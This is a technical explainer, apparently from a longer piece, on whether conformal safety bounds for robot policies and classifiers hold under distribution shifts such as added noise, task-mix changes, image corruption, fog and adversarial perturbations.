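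It is unclear what changed in the temperature test. Singh and colleagues label the two conditions "temp_x0.1" and "temp_x0.2" and say they differ in temperature, which controls how random a policy's sampled actions are. But the software package *hf libero pro* lists a suite called "libero_object_temp" under temporary evaluation tasks. If "temp" also means "temporary" in Singh and colleagues' labels, the test may have changed the tasks rather than the policy's randomness. The policy may also have had no temperature to change. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe OpenVLA-OFT as predicting actions with a deterministic regression head, which has no temperature setting. However, Singh and colleagues refer to discrete action tokens, so they may have used a different version.

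More seriously, the study doesn't report the violation rate without abstention for any of the shifted conditions. If the held-out objects were easy, an arm that never abstained might have done nearly as well.

### Why the medians stayed below 5%

The unshifted median violation rate was 2.3 points below the 5% target, and the shifts raised it by 1.1 to 1.7 points, an increase of 41% to 63%. If the unshifted median had been exactly 5%, the same proportional increases would have raised it to between 7% and 8%. Whether the bound survives therefore depends on why the unshifted median was below the target, and whether another engineer could count on the same margin.

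Part of it arises because the calibration rule limits only the joint rate, which is the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. Multiplying the medians in the table gives a rough joint rate of 2.1% without a shift and 2.6% to 3.2% with one. The joint rate therefore probably stayed well below its limit throughout, which is the best evidence in the study's favour.

The theorem in *BOKBO* applies the same 5% limit to executed movements alone, but the rule does not guarantee that limit for them. Singh and colleagues justify the simpler calibration method by saying that the executed-violation rate is monotone in the threshold, but only the joint rate is.

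The paper's results are hard to reconcile with the theorem even before any shift. The theorem assumes nothing about the quality of the risk score, so it should apply equally to the two untrained scores. But the bound held in only 15% of splits when the score was the policy's confidence, and in 12% when it was disagreement. Sampling candidates from the policy instead of adding noise improved the confidence score's results, but its median violation rate was still 6.7%. The quality of the learned predictor also mattered. The bound held in 86% of splits when the predictor used DINOv2 features (from a pretrained vision model), but in 62% when it used crude image summaries. The executed movements were safe largely because the predictor was good, and a predictor can get worse when conditions change.

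The rest of the slack is harder to explain, because the published rule should leave less. This is clearest in the larger runs. With 375 calibration decisions, the joint rate should average about 4.8%, or about 6% of executed movements at the reported execution rate of 0.80, but the reported median was 3.1%.

Singh and colleagues report that the joint bound held in 95% of splits, which is also too high. The test part has 375 decisions, so it meets the 5% limit on the joint rate if at most 18 of them are executed violations. If the unsafe decisions from the calibration and test parts are ranked together by risk score, from lowest to highest, this happens when the eighteenth calibration case, which sets the threshold, comes before the nineteenth test case. Because the split is random and the parts are equally large, the probability of this is only about 57%.

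Their code must therefore have been more cautious than the rule in the paper. They cannot have run the formula as printed, because it takes the smallest qualifying threshold instead of the largest, and the arm would never have moved. The code they did run gave consistent results without a shift, with the bound holding in 83% of splits on the spatial suite and in 84% with a second policy. But an engineer who implements the corrected formula should expect violation rates much closer to the target, with little margin for a shift.

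The study also compares BOKBO with a plain threshold, chosen on validation data without a guarantee. In the larger runs, the plain threshold's median violation rate was 3.4%, close to BOKBO's 3.1%. The 95th percentile across splits differed more, at 14.3% for the plain threshold and 6.1% for BOKBO. Calibration clearly helped when nothing had changed, but Singh and colleagues did not repeat the comparison under shift, so nobody knows whether this advantage lasts.

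All of this took place in simulation, and they limit their safety claims accordingly.

### Other monitors under similar changes

Studies of failure detectors on modified versions of LIBERO found much larger losses. Podolinsky and colleagues used LIBERO-X, a harder variant. In 14 runs, they held out individual tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as stacking. The standard conformal threshold on false alarms, one of their comparison methods, met its target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks, which is roughly what the theory predicts for a rule with no slack. On unseen tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of runs.

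Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn then Test for their own detector, which builds in a safety margin. In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, it found no threshold it could certify. Where it did certify one, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with all runs on familiar tasks. The target for catching failures early enough held in 57–90%. Podolinsky and colleagues treat these percentages as trends because there were so few runs. Eight of the 14 runs also held out an entire skill, which is a bigger change than swapping one grocery item for another.

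*SAFECAST* tested changes in conditions such as lighting, clutter and wording while keeping the tasks recognisable. It does not report false-alarm rates, but one can be estimated from its other results. For the policy π0, the unmodified SAFE detector was calibrated on LIBERO-Spatial, with 45 successful rollouts in the calibration set, and tested on 2,406 rollouts from the perturbed benchmark LIBERO-Plus. The detector caught essentially all of the 860 failures. Its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.845 at α = 0.05. Assuming no missed failures, that score implies about 315 false alarms among the 1,546 successes, a rate of 20% compared with the 5% target.

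These results conflict with BOKBO's less than they appear to. When conditions become unfamiliar, risk scores tend to rise for safe and unsafe behaviour alike. Successful rollouts then cross the threshold, which breaks a limit on false alarms, but the arm also abstains more often, which partly protects a limit on executed violations. BOKBO's falling execution rates fit this pattern. If the scores of unsafe movements do not rise with the danger, this protection fails and neither kind of monitor gives a warning.

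The size of the change also matters, and BOKBO's shifts are relatively mild. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes policies that score above 90% on the standard benchmark but make nearly identical movements after the target object is moved, replaced or removed. Lee and Har tested the policy π0.5 on 12 perturbed suites from LIBERO-PRO. Its success rate ranged from 97.8%, where only the objects' appearance had changed, to 11.0%, where objects in long tasks had moved. They set a 5% false-alarm threshold on 50 successful unshifted rollouts per suite and kept it fixed, noting that the guarantee no longer applied. Their detector's balanced accuracy averaged 0.760 across the 12 suites, so its false-alarm and missed-failure rates added up to 48%. Even if false alarms had stayed at 5%, it would have missed 43% of the failures.

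## What happens when noise exceeds the calibrated range?

Of the shifts that Singh and colleagues tried on their simulated arm, only stronger noise on the arm's movements broke the bound by their own standard. The system adds this noise, of strength σ, to the policy's proposal to make its eight candidates. Singh and colleagues calibrated the bound at σ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, then measured violations at 0.20 and at four higher strengths, with a target of 5%.

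| Noise strength σ | Median violation rate among executed movements |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.4% |
| 0.21 | 5.4% |
| 0.22 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 11.2% |

The paper describes the decline as gradual, and the curve has no sudden jump. Each extra 0.01 of noise adds about one percentage point to the rate at first and half a point later. But if the rate rises linearly between the first two rows, it passes 5% at σ = 0.206, only 3% above the strongest calibrated noise. At σ = 0.25 the bound held in 34% of splits, compared with 86% inside the calibrated range.

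### The average over noise levels

The 4.4% rate at σ = 0.20 is below the target, but well above the 2.7% that Singh and colleagues report for all calibrated strengths combined. The guarantee allows this because it averages over noise levels, just as it averages over tasks. If the combined rate had been exactly 5% and the ratio between the two rates had stayed the same, the rate at σ = 0.20 would have been about 8%. An operator who always runs the arm at σ = 0.20 therefore has no 5% guarantee, even though calibration included that strength.

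A separate threshold for each noise strength would fix this, since the system always has access to its own σ, but splitting the 375 calibration decisions equally among five strengths would leave only 75 for each.

### More danger, less caution

At σ = 0.25, the arm executed 84% of its decisions, up from 78% in the calibrated range. Under the milder shifts it had executed fewer, which limited the number of unsafe movements. For every 1,000 decisions, the medians imply about 21 unsafe movements out of 780 in the calibrated range and about 73 out of 840 at σ = 0.25. Task success fell from 0.70 to 0.59.

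These figures also imply a joint rate of about 7.3%, and the calibration rule does limit this rate. It had stayed near 3% under the other shifts, but here it also exceeded the 5% limit, even though the unshifted results were below that limit by an unexplained margin.

Two correlations suggest why the arm became less cautious. The learned predictor's score had a rank correlation of −0.38 with violations and +0.14 with noise strength. If both figures describe the same score, stronger noise shifted it slightly in the direction associated with fewer violations. Noisier movements would then have looked a little safer, and more of them would have passed the threshold.

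### Why some scores measure only the noise

The two scores that need no training, the policy's confidence and the disagreement among candidates, tracked σ almost perfectly and violations hardly at all.

For disagreement, a line of algebra explains this. Candidate j is a₀ + σξⱼ, where a₀ is the policy's proposal and ξⱼ is a random vector. Singh and colleagues define disagreement as the largest distance between any two candidates, and the difference between two candidates is

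(a₀ + σξⱼ) − (a₀ + σξₖ) = σ(ξⱼ − ξₖ).

The proposal cancels out, leaving σ times a random quantity that does not depend on the camera image, the object or the policy. Confidence fails similarly, because it mostly reflects how far the noise pushed the chosen candidate from the proposal.

A threshold on such a score selects movements by noise level, not by safety. Suppose the five noise strengths are equally common and violations do not depend on σ. With 375 calibration decisions, the rule would let the arm execute a little over half the time. It would execute everything at σ = 0.02 and 0.05, most movements at 0.10, and nothing at 0.15 or 0.20. As with a random risk score, the joint rate would meet its limit, but 8.6% of the executed movements would still be unsafe. At σ = 0.25 the arm would stop. Disagreement therefore reliably indicates that the noise has left the calibrated range, but it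 adds no information about this because the system itself sets σ.

Singh and colleagues also say that σ is uncorrelated with whether a candidate is unsafe, which seems to conflict with their noise curve. Both can be true because violations are rare, which keeps the correlation small even if noise raises the violation rate. If that rate rose steadily from 1% at the weakest calibrated noise to 4.4% at the strongest, the rank correlation would be only about 0.07, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the noise is harmless.

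The untrained scores improved when the system sampled candidates from the probabilities that the policy assigns to possible actions. A temperature setting controls how widely the samples spread. When the policy assigns one action a high probability, the samples agree, so disagreement now depends on the scene.

| Score | Correlation with noise strength | Correlation with violations (added noise) | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with violations (temperature sampling) |
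|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy confidence | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Disagreement | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Learned predictor | 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.08 | −0.40 |

With temperature sampling, a threshold on confidence met the 5% target in 49% of splits, compared with 15% with added noise. This is still too unreliable for a safety limit, but the confidence score now contains some information about danger.

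### Corrupted images

Engineers choose σ, so they can avoid this failure by keeping it within the calibrated range, but they can't control fog, blur or a failing camera. The best measurements of these effects come from image classifiers, where the predicted set is a list of possible labels.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calibrated a classifier on 1,000 clean photographs and tested it on 49,000 corrupted ones. The corrupted images came from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies artificial corruptions to photographs at five levels of severity. The target coverage was 90%. Under random pixel noise, standard conformal prediction had 87% coverage at severity 1 and 50% at severity 5, where the error rate was five times the intended 10%.

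Long and colleagues also tested Lévy–Prokhorov thresholds, choosing the local and global radii so that average coverage reached 90% at severity 1. For a stricter version, which also protects against an unlucky calibration set, the guarantee held at severities 1 and 2 for pixel noise, motion blur and fog, then gradually failed. Under mild motion blur, this version's median predicted set contained 6.8 of the 1,000 possible labels, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary version.

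The type of corruption matters as much as its severity. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports results for all 15 corruptions in the benchmark, again with thresholds set on clean images. At severity 5, coverage was 75% when the images were too bright and 5% when they had lost contrast. In the low-contrast case, 76% of the prediction sets were empty because no label's score passed the fixed threshold.

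On low-contrast images, the classifier's non-empty sets contained the true label only about 22% of the time. Of these images, 24% had a non-empty set, and 5% had a set containing the true label. This failure looks safer than the one in the noise experiment because an empty set gives a robot a reason to stop, but the robot can't rely on the sets that aren't empty.

The choice of score affects how the sets respond. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) compares scores for three models that match images to written labels. One uses only each label's probability. Another scores a label by adding up the probabilities of all labels ranked at least as high as it, so the set tends to grow when the model spreads its probability over many labels. On photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, coverage was 29–45%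 with the simple score and 65–82% with the cumulative one, against a target of 90%.

The cumulative score still left some classes poorly covered when average coverage was high. When Sharma and Dutta blurred photographs of 196 car models, overall coverage stayed near 91% until the harshest blur, but the worst-covered car model had only 9–20% coverage at every severity. The effect of blur also depended on the classifier. On food photographs, blur lowered coverage to 81% for one classifier and raised it above the target for another.

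### Fog and robot sensors

The same averaging problem occurs with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *KEPT* (2026) calibrates the distance a ground robot should keep from the walls of an enclosed space. With one margin for all conditions, coverage fell below its 90% target in thick fog. Where the view was clear, the same margin was so large that open passages counted as closed.

*KEPT* addresses this problem by using a separate margin for each level of degradation. The robot divides its view into 30-degree wedges and compares the share of laser pulses that return in each wedge with the share its map predicts. If the ratio of actual to predicted returns is low, the robot treats that part of the view as degraded and uses a larger margin. The method needs no weather labels, and two directions in the same scan can have different margins.

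Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCORE*, use a continuous version for drones. They estimate visibility from the number of returning pulses and require the margin to grow as returns disappear. Coverage still met the 90% target when they tested on a severity level they had left out of calibration. They treat this as a check on their simulator, not as evidence about real fog.

In both methods, the score that selects the margin measures the disturbance, much as disagreement measured σ. This works because a second quantity, the error in the measured distance to the wall, determines how large the margin should be at each severity. The approach fixes the pooling problem within the calibrated range, but beyond that range it depends on the fitted trend continuing. Kim and Kim also point out that no finite margin can guarantee coverage in parts of the scene from which a sensor receives nothing. They add a thermal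 camera to cover some of these gaps.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

The noise discussed so far was not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses, but an attacker can search for the small change that does the most damage. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, found that such attacks quickly drove the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction close to zero, even when the changes were tiny.

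The number of pixels explains much of the difference. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image contains 3,072 values. We measure a change to the image by its length r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. A random change typically moves the image only about r/55 in the direction that worsens the score most, because √3,072 is about 55. An attacker can move it the full r in that direction. If values range from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.25 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.0045, or roughly one step out of 255.

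Robust conformal prediction promises coverage of at least 1−α even after the worst change of length up to r. A common way to achieve this is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every image before the model processes it. Suppose this noise has standard deviation s, and the predicted set for a clean image contains the true label with probability p over the added noise. After any change of length up to r, that probability is still at least

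Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. The reason is overlap. The noisy versions of the clean image and those of the altered image form two clouds whose centres are at most r apart. If r is small compared with s, the clouds largely coincide, and no classifier, however erratic, can behave very differently on them.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, apply this formula to the conformal guarantee as a whole. They add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, which keeps them exchangeable. The formula is convex in p, so applying it to the average coverage gives a valid lower limit for average coverage after an attack. To keep 90% coverage in the worst case, they calibrate for the higher level Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/s).

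The table shows the trade-off for s = 0.5 on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and ImageNet with 1,000. The levels follow from the formula, and Zargarbashi and colleagues measured the average set sizes.

| Attack length r | Level needed to keep 90% | Average set, CIFAR-10 | Average set, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 2.7 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 3.7 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 5.3 | 98 |
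| 0.75 | 99.7% | 10 (all) | 275 |

At r = 1.0, the ImageNet sets contained all 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 sets jumped to all ten classes because each run had only about 205 calibration images. A level of 99.7% needs about 370, so no finite threshold qualified. More images would have given smaller sets, though probably still larger than 5.3 classes.

Smoothing also adds computation. Earlier methods ran the model about 10,000 times per image, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10. The newer method needs only one run. However, its guarantee averages over the added noise, so an attacker who could predict that noise could break the guarantee.

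The method extends to conformal risk control. Suppose an attacker alters only the grocery arm's camera image, by a length of up to half the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. The engineer would have to calibrate for a joint rate of about 1.6% to keep the actual rate below 5%. With 375 calibration decisions, this would cut the number of permitted violations from 17 to 4.

None of this protects much against ordinary sensor noise, because the certified noise lengths are small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each value is hardly visible, but its total length is about 3.9, far beyond the length at which the prediction sets contain every class. The classifier may cope well with that noise, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that nobody has yet connected this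 kind of robustness to distribution shift in general.

Attackers can also make large changes to a small area, for example with a printed sticker. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends VLA policies against changes of any strength within a square of limited size. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that wherever the square is, at least one mask hides it completely. It certifies a movement only if the policy's output under one mask stays close to the same value when any other mask is added. One of these pairs of masks must hide the sticker, so a certified movement is close to one that the policy would have produced without seeing it.

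In this system, conformal prediction only sets how close the outputs must be to pass the check. It uses clean episodes to set this tolerance so that at most a share α of new clean episodes fail. The protection against stickers comes from the geometry of the masks and does not depend on exchangeability. However, a lower α requires a looser tolerance, so a certified movement may differ more from the one without the sticker. The certificate covers only consistency, so if the policy would have crushed the carton without any sticker, the system can certify that movement too.

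## What happens when the mix of tasks changes?

A pooled bound can fail even when every task is as dangerous as it was during calibration. The pooled violation rate is an average weighted by how often each task occurs, so it rises on a day with more of the difficult tasks. Singh and colleagues report enough detail about their simulated grocery arm to calculate the increase.

### More ketchup, same arm

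These per-task results use one threshold for all ten tasks and a target of 5%. The paper calls the violation rate "conditional", a term it usually uses for a rate among executed movements.

| Task | Violation rate among executed movements | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ketchup | 12.4% | 0.54 |
| Tomato sauce | 10.3% | 0.41 |
| Milk | 8.7% | 0.52 |
| Alphabet soup | 4.5% | 0.85 |
| Salad dressing | 2.9% | 0.82 |
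| Five other tasks combined | 1.8% | 0.90 |

The arm executes fewer movements on the harder tasks, so each task has to count in proportion to its executed movements. If task t makes up a share qₜ of all decisions, has execution rate eₜ and violation rate vₜ, then

overall violation rate = Σ qₜeₜvₜ / Σ qₜeₜ.

If 1,000 decisions are split equally among the ten tasks, the arm executes 764 movements: 54 with ketchup, 41 with tomato sauce, 52 with milk, 85 with soup, 82 with dressing and 450 with the other five items. Multiplying each number by its violation rate gives 6.7 + 4.2 + 4.5 + 3.8 + 2.4 + 8.1 = 29.7 unsafe movements, or 3.9% of the 764.

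Now suppose half of the decisions come from the ketchup, tomato sauce and milk tasks, in equal parts, and the rest are split equally among the other seven tasks. The arm executes 686 movements, of which 36 are unsafe. If all of the decisions come from the three hard tasks, it executes 490 movements, of which 51 are unsafe.

| Share of decisions from the three hard tasks | Execution rate | Violation rate among executed movements | Joint rate |
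|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (equal task shares) | 0.76 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 0.49 | 10.5% | 5.1% |

The violation rate passes 5% when the three tasks supply about 47% of the decisions. The joint rate, which is the one the calibration rule limits, passes 5% only in the most extreme case, because the arm abstains more on hard tasks. Even so, someone working beside the arm on a sauces-only shift sees one unsafe movement in ten.

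Knowing the per-task rates lets us calculate that the change from 30% to 50% raises the joint rate by 0.6 percentage points. If we knew only the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is 0.2, we would have to allow for a rise of 20 points.

The per-task rates are uncertain, though. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues give median violation rates of 6.1% for ketchup, 4.3% for tomato sauce and 4.8% for milk, about half of the figures above. With these medians, the three mixes give 2.9%, 3.3% and 5.1%. The 2.9% is also closer to their reported overall median of 3.1%. A few very bad splits could pull an average well above the median, which may explain part of the gap. Harder tasks raise the violation rate with either set of figures, but whether a half-and-half mix is enough to break the bound depends on which set is used.

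### A threshold for each task

The violation rate for any mix is an average of the per-task rates, so it can't exceed the worst of them. If every task stays below 5%, every mix of those tasks does too. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) likewise notes that a coverage guarantee for each group still holds however the groups' proportions change.

Mondrian calibration provides a guarantee for each task by dividing the calibration set by task and computing a separate threshold from each part. Each task then needs at least 19 calibration cases at ε = 0.05, so the 130 LIBERO tasks would need at least 2,470 labelled decisions in total.

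Singh and colleagues had about 38 calibration decisions per task, but their formula requires 40 to permit even one executed violation. The pooled rule allows 17 violations among 375 decisions, while the ten separate rules allow none, so each task's threshold must lie just below the lowest risk score of any unsafe calibration decision for that task.

| | One threshold | One threshold per task |
|---|---|---|
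| Splits in which the bound held, worst task | 71% | 93% |
| Splits in which the bound held, median task | 93% | 96% |
| Median violation rate, all tasks | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Median execution rate | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Task success | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The worst task improved a lot, while the amount of work completed fell modestly. The overall violation rate rose slightly, probably because the separate thresholds are looser for easy tasks. The thresholds ranged from 0.041 for ketchup to 0.78 for cream cheese.

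The per-task rule shares two weaknesses with the pooled rule. First, it limits only the joint rate, so if the arm executes half of its ketchup decisions, up to 10% of the executed ones can be unsafe. Second, a threshold set from 38 cases can easily be too loose by chance. The true joint rate for ketchup exceeds 5% if the 38 calibration decisions include none of the lowest-scored unsafe decisions that make up 5% of all ketchup decisions. The chance of that is 0.95³⁸, or 14%. The chance that it happens for at least one of the three hard tasks is about 37%.

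### Reweighting when the new mix is known

An engineer who has too few cases for separate thresholds, but knows what the future mix will be, can reweight the pooled data. If ketchup was a tenth of the calibration decisions and will be a sixth of the future ones, each ketchup decision in the calibration data should count 10/6 (about 1.67) times. In general, a task with share p in calibration and q in deployment gets the weight q/p. This weight is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a case under the new process divided by its probability under the old one.

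Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to use such weights without losing the guarantee. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change in frequency while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Their proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we see all n+1 cases, old and new, without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability each has the same chance, 1/(n+1), of being the new one. Under covariate shift, if case i is the new one, the probability of the whole collection is

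p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(zₙ₊₁) × w(xᵢ),

where p(z) is a case's probability under the calibration process and w(x) is the likelihood ratio for its input. The product of the p terms is the same whichever case is new, so the chance that it is case i is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n+1 weights.

The engineer therefore sets the threshold using weights instead of ranks. They sort the calibration scores and add up the weights, starting from the lowest score, until the sum reaches a share 1−α of the total. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score the method treats as infinite. Coverage is then at least 1−α under the new mix.

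The same argument works for conformal risk control. With half of the work on the three hard tasks and 375 calibration decisions, the permitted total stays at about 17, but each executed violation counts as 1.67 on a hard task and 0.71 on an easier one, so ten violations on hard tasks reach the limit. Reweighting is much harder when the loss is not monotone in the threshold. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bound to this case, and its main error term grows in proportion to the largest weight. If ketchup went from a tenth of the decisions to half, its weight would be 5, and their bound on the excess for 100 candidate thresholds and 1,000 cases would rise from 0.056 to 0.28.

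### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes some of the data count for less, so the threshold varies more from one calibration set to the next. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases that effectively remain is

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For the arm's 375 decisions, this gives 315 when the three hard tasks make up half of the work. It gives 135 when the ketchup task alone makes up half, and about 112 when only the three hard tasks remain, because the other decisions then have zero weight.

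The rule of thumb worked well in an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues. They used 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, each with five input variables, and resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs. Over 5,000 trials with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 82.2% coverage and the weighted version averaged 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more between trials, but no more than it varied for unweighted calibration on the effective number of cases.

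### Many tasks with few cases each

Bhattacharyya and Barber studied the case where only the proportions of known groups change. Their method computes the distribution of scores within each group, mixes these distributions in the future proportions, and takes the score at level 1−α of the mixture. Coverage is at least

1 − α − max(qₖ/nₖ),

where group k has nₖ calibration cases and makes up a share qₖ of the future work, and the maximum runs over groups that have data. For the arm with half of its work on the hard tasks, the possible loss is (1/6)/37.5, or 0.4 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) groups cases by outcome instead, and removes the loss by subtracting the same kind of term from α before calibration.

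This bound is most useful when there are many tasks. With 100 equally common tasks and one calibration case for each, coverage falls by at most one percentage point. Separate thresholds at a 5% target would need 1,900 cases. But the reweighted guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over the stated mix. The ketchup task can still be far above 5%, and if the mix changes again, the weights are wrong.

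A single task with too few calibration cases can lower coverage disproportionately. Bhattacharyya and Barber simulated groups with 100 calibration cases each, except for one group that had a single case. When there were few groups, coverage fell short by nearly as much as when every group had only one case. They made the simulation as hard as possible by placing the small group's scores right around the threshold, and they expect typical losses to depend more on the average group size.

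An engineer can estimate the future mix of tasks by recording which task comes up in each of m future decisions. Using this estimate instead of the exact mix lowers coverage by at most a further 1/(m+1), which is one percentage point for 99 recorded decisions. Recording tasks takes much less work than collecting new calibration data, because nobody has to measure whether the movements were safe.

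### When the change has no list of tasks

Often an engineer knows only that the new camera images look different. The weight for each image is then a ratio of two unknown probability densities. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new, unlabelled ones. If the classifier estimates that an input has probability p̂ of being new, the input's weight is p̂/(1−p̂), up to a constant that cancels out.

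On the airfoil data, this raised average coverage to 91.0% with either of two classifiers. Even with only five input dimensions, one classifier assigned a probability of 1 that an input was new in about 2% of cases. This made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, and a classifier can separate two sets of images by an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the wall. Barber and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee requires the ratio to be known exactly or approximated well.

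Sometimes the images differ only because the mix of tasks has changed, while the images and outcomes within each task are distributed as before. The ratio for an image together with its task label then equals the ratio for the label alone, so the engineer can ignore the pixels and compute the weights by counting tasks. But if the ketchup also comes in a new bottle that the gripper squeezes harder, the task counts will not reflect that change, and the weights will seem more precise than they are.

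### A new task has no weight

Reweighting fails for a task that was absent from calibration. Its share p was zero, so the weight q/p is infinite, and there are no cases to apply it to. Bhattacharyya and Barber's method treats every score from the missing task as infinite. If the new task makes up 3% of the work and the target coverage is 95%, coverage on the familiar tasks has to reach 0.95/0.97, or 97.9%. Once the new task exceeds 5% of the work, no finite threshold can guarantee the target. An arm that can recognise an unfamiliar task could abstain on it and keep its normal threshold for the rest.

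Engineers hope that a risk score learned on some tasks will also work on others. Singh and colleagues tested this by training their violation predictor on seven tasks and evaluating it on the other three.

| Held-out task | Bound held | Bound held when the task was included | Median violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | 74% | 83% | 5.2% |
| Milk | 71% | 79% | 5.7% |
| Ketchup | 42% | 71% | 9.4% |

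Singh and colleagues count the bound as holding for tomato sauce and milk. But the median violation rates for both are above 5%, so all three tasks failed by the standard they applied to their other shifts. The figures are also inconsistent, because the median violation rate can't be 5.2% if the 5% bound holds in 74% of splits. The result for ketchup is still clear enough, and they conclude that a new, difficult task requires recalibration.

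This was a severe test because the three held-out tasks are the most dangerous. Assuming all ten tasks were equally common, those three produced about 84% of the unsafe candidate movements, so the predictor had few unsafe examples to learn from. The predictor also takes a learned code for each task as input, and training never adjusts the codes for the held-out tasks.

### A threshold that changes over time

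The failure detector *SAFE* was built for unseen tasks. It computes a failure score at every timestep from the internal features of a VLA policy. One version of the score is a running total, so it rises during successful rollouts too. A constant threshold low enough to catch early failures would therefore raise false alarms late in successful rollouts.

*SAFE* uses functional conformal prediction, which treats the whole curve of scores as a single case. From successful rollouts, the method computes the average score μₜ at each timestep t and a scale sₜ for how much the scores vary there. For each calibration rollout, it finds the largest value that (score − μₜ)/sₜ reaches at any time. It ranks these maxima and picks a cut-off c in the usual way. The alarm threshold is then

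μₜ + c·sₜ.

A successful rollout crosses this curve only if its maximum exceeds c, so the usual limit on false alarms applies. But successes on new tasks may not be exchangeable with successes on old ones.

The experiments calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on others. The table also shows how well the scores rank rollouts, as the chance that a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one. Random scores would give 50%. The false-alarm results come from one random split of the tasks.

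| Policy and test | Ranking, familiar tasks | Ranking, unseen tasks | False alarms on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73% | 73% | near target |
| π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | 90% | 85% | near target |
| π0, LIBERO | 74% | 73% | above target |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90% | 80% | above target |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 87% | 64% | above target |

Ranking failures above successes did not guarantee a valid threshold. For π0 on LIBERO, the scores separated failures from successes about equally well on familiar and unseen tasks, but the false alarm rate exceeded its limit. A threshold depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. If a new task raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more of the successful rollouts exceed the threshold and trigger false alarms.

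A navigation experiment isolates the role of exchangeability. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) also use one maximum score per episode in *ENCP*, for agents that follow written directions through buildings. When they split the episodes at random between calibration and testing, the share of routes with every correct action in the predicted sets was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated on buildings from the policy's training data and tested on new ones, that share fell below the target in five of six combinations of policy and dataset.

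### High average coverage, none for some classes

Separate thresholds protect against a new mix only as long as each task stays the same. Sharma and Dutta examined what happens when a task changes, again with three image-labelling models. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on photographs and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes. This changed the images while keeping the proportions of the classes the same.

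With the cumulative score, overall coverage was about 86% for all three models, but 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 drawings per class, a valid 90% method would almost never produce coverage that low by chance. In the worst class, the predicted sets never contained the true label. The 86% figure therefore applies only to a user whose drawings are spread evenly over the classes. Someone who mostly draws objects from the worst 5% of classes would get 57% coverage at best.

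Setting a separate threshold for each class raised coverage of the worst class from about 20% to over 50% on photographs, but on drawings it stayed at zero. The thresholds that the classes needed for drawings were only weakly correlated with those that worked for photographs, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. For one model, the average prediction set also grew from 27 labels to 45.

Sharma and Dutta also couldn't tell from the photographs which classes would fail on drawings. A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs each had a correlation of at most 0.19 with its coverage on drawings. Accuracy on drawings had a correlation of about 0.7, but measuring it requires labelled drawings. Raising the overall coverage target to 99.9% didn't solve the problem either. For one model, the worst class still had only 31% coverage, with an average of 453 labels in each set.

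Only labelled drawings of every class helped much, but many are needed. A 90% target requires at least nine per class, because the threshold is infinite with fewer. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage of the worst class reached about 53%.

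## Does a bound carry over to another policy or robot body?

Most of the shifts so far changed the robot's work, but its policy or body can change too. A software update can put a new policy on the same arm, or a factory can buy a different arm. A new policy proposes different movements, but the same movement with the same carton still produces the same force. If the risk score depends only on the camera images and the proposed movement, the change in policy resembles covariate shift. With a new body, the same command can produce a different force. Reweighting can't help then, because the old labels describe outcomes that the new robot would not produce.

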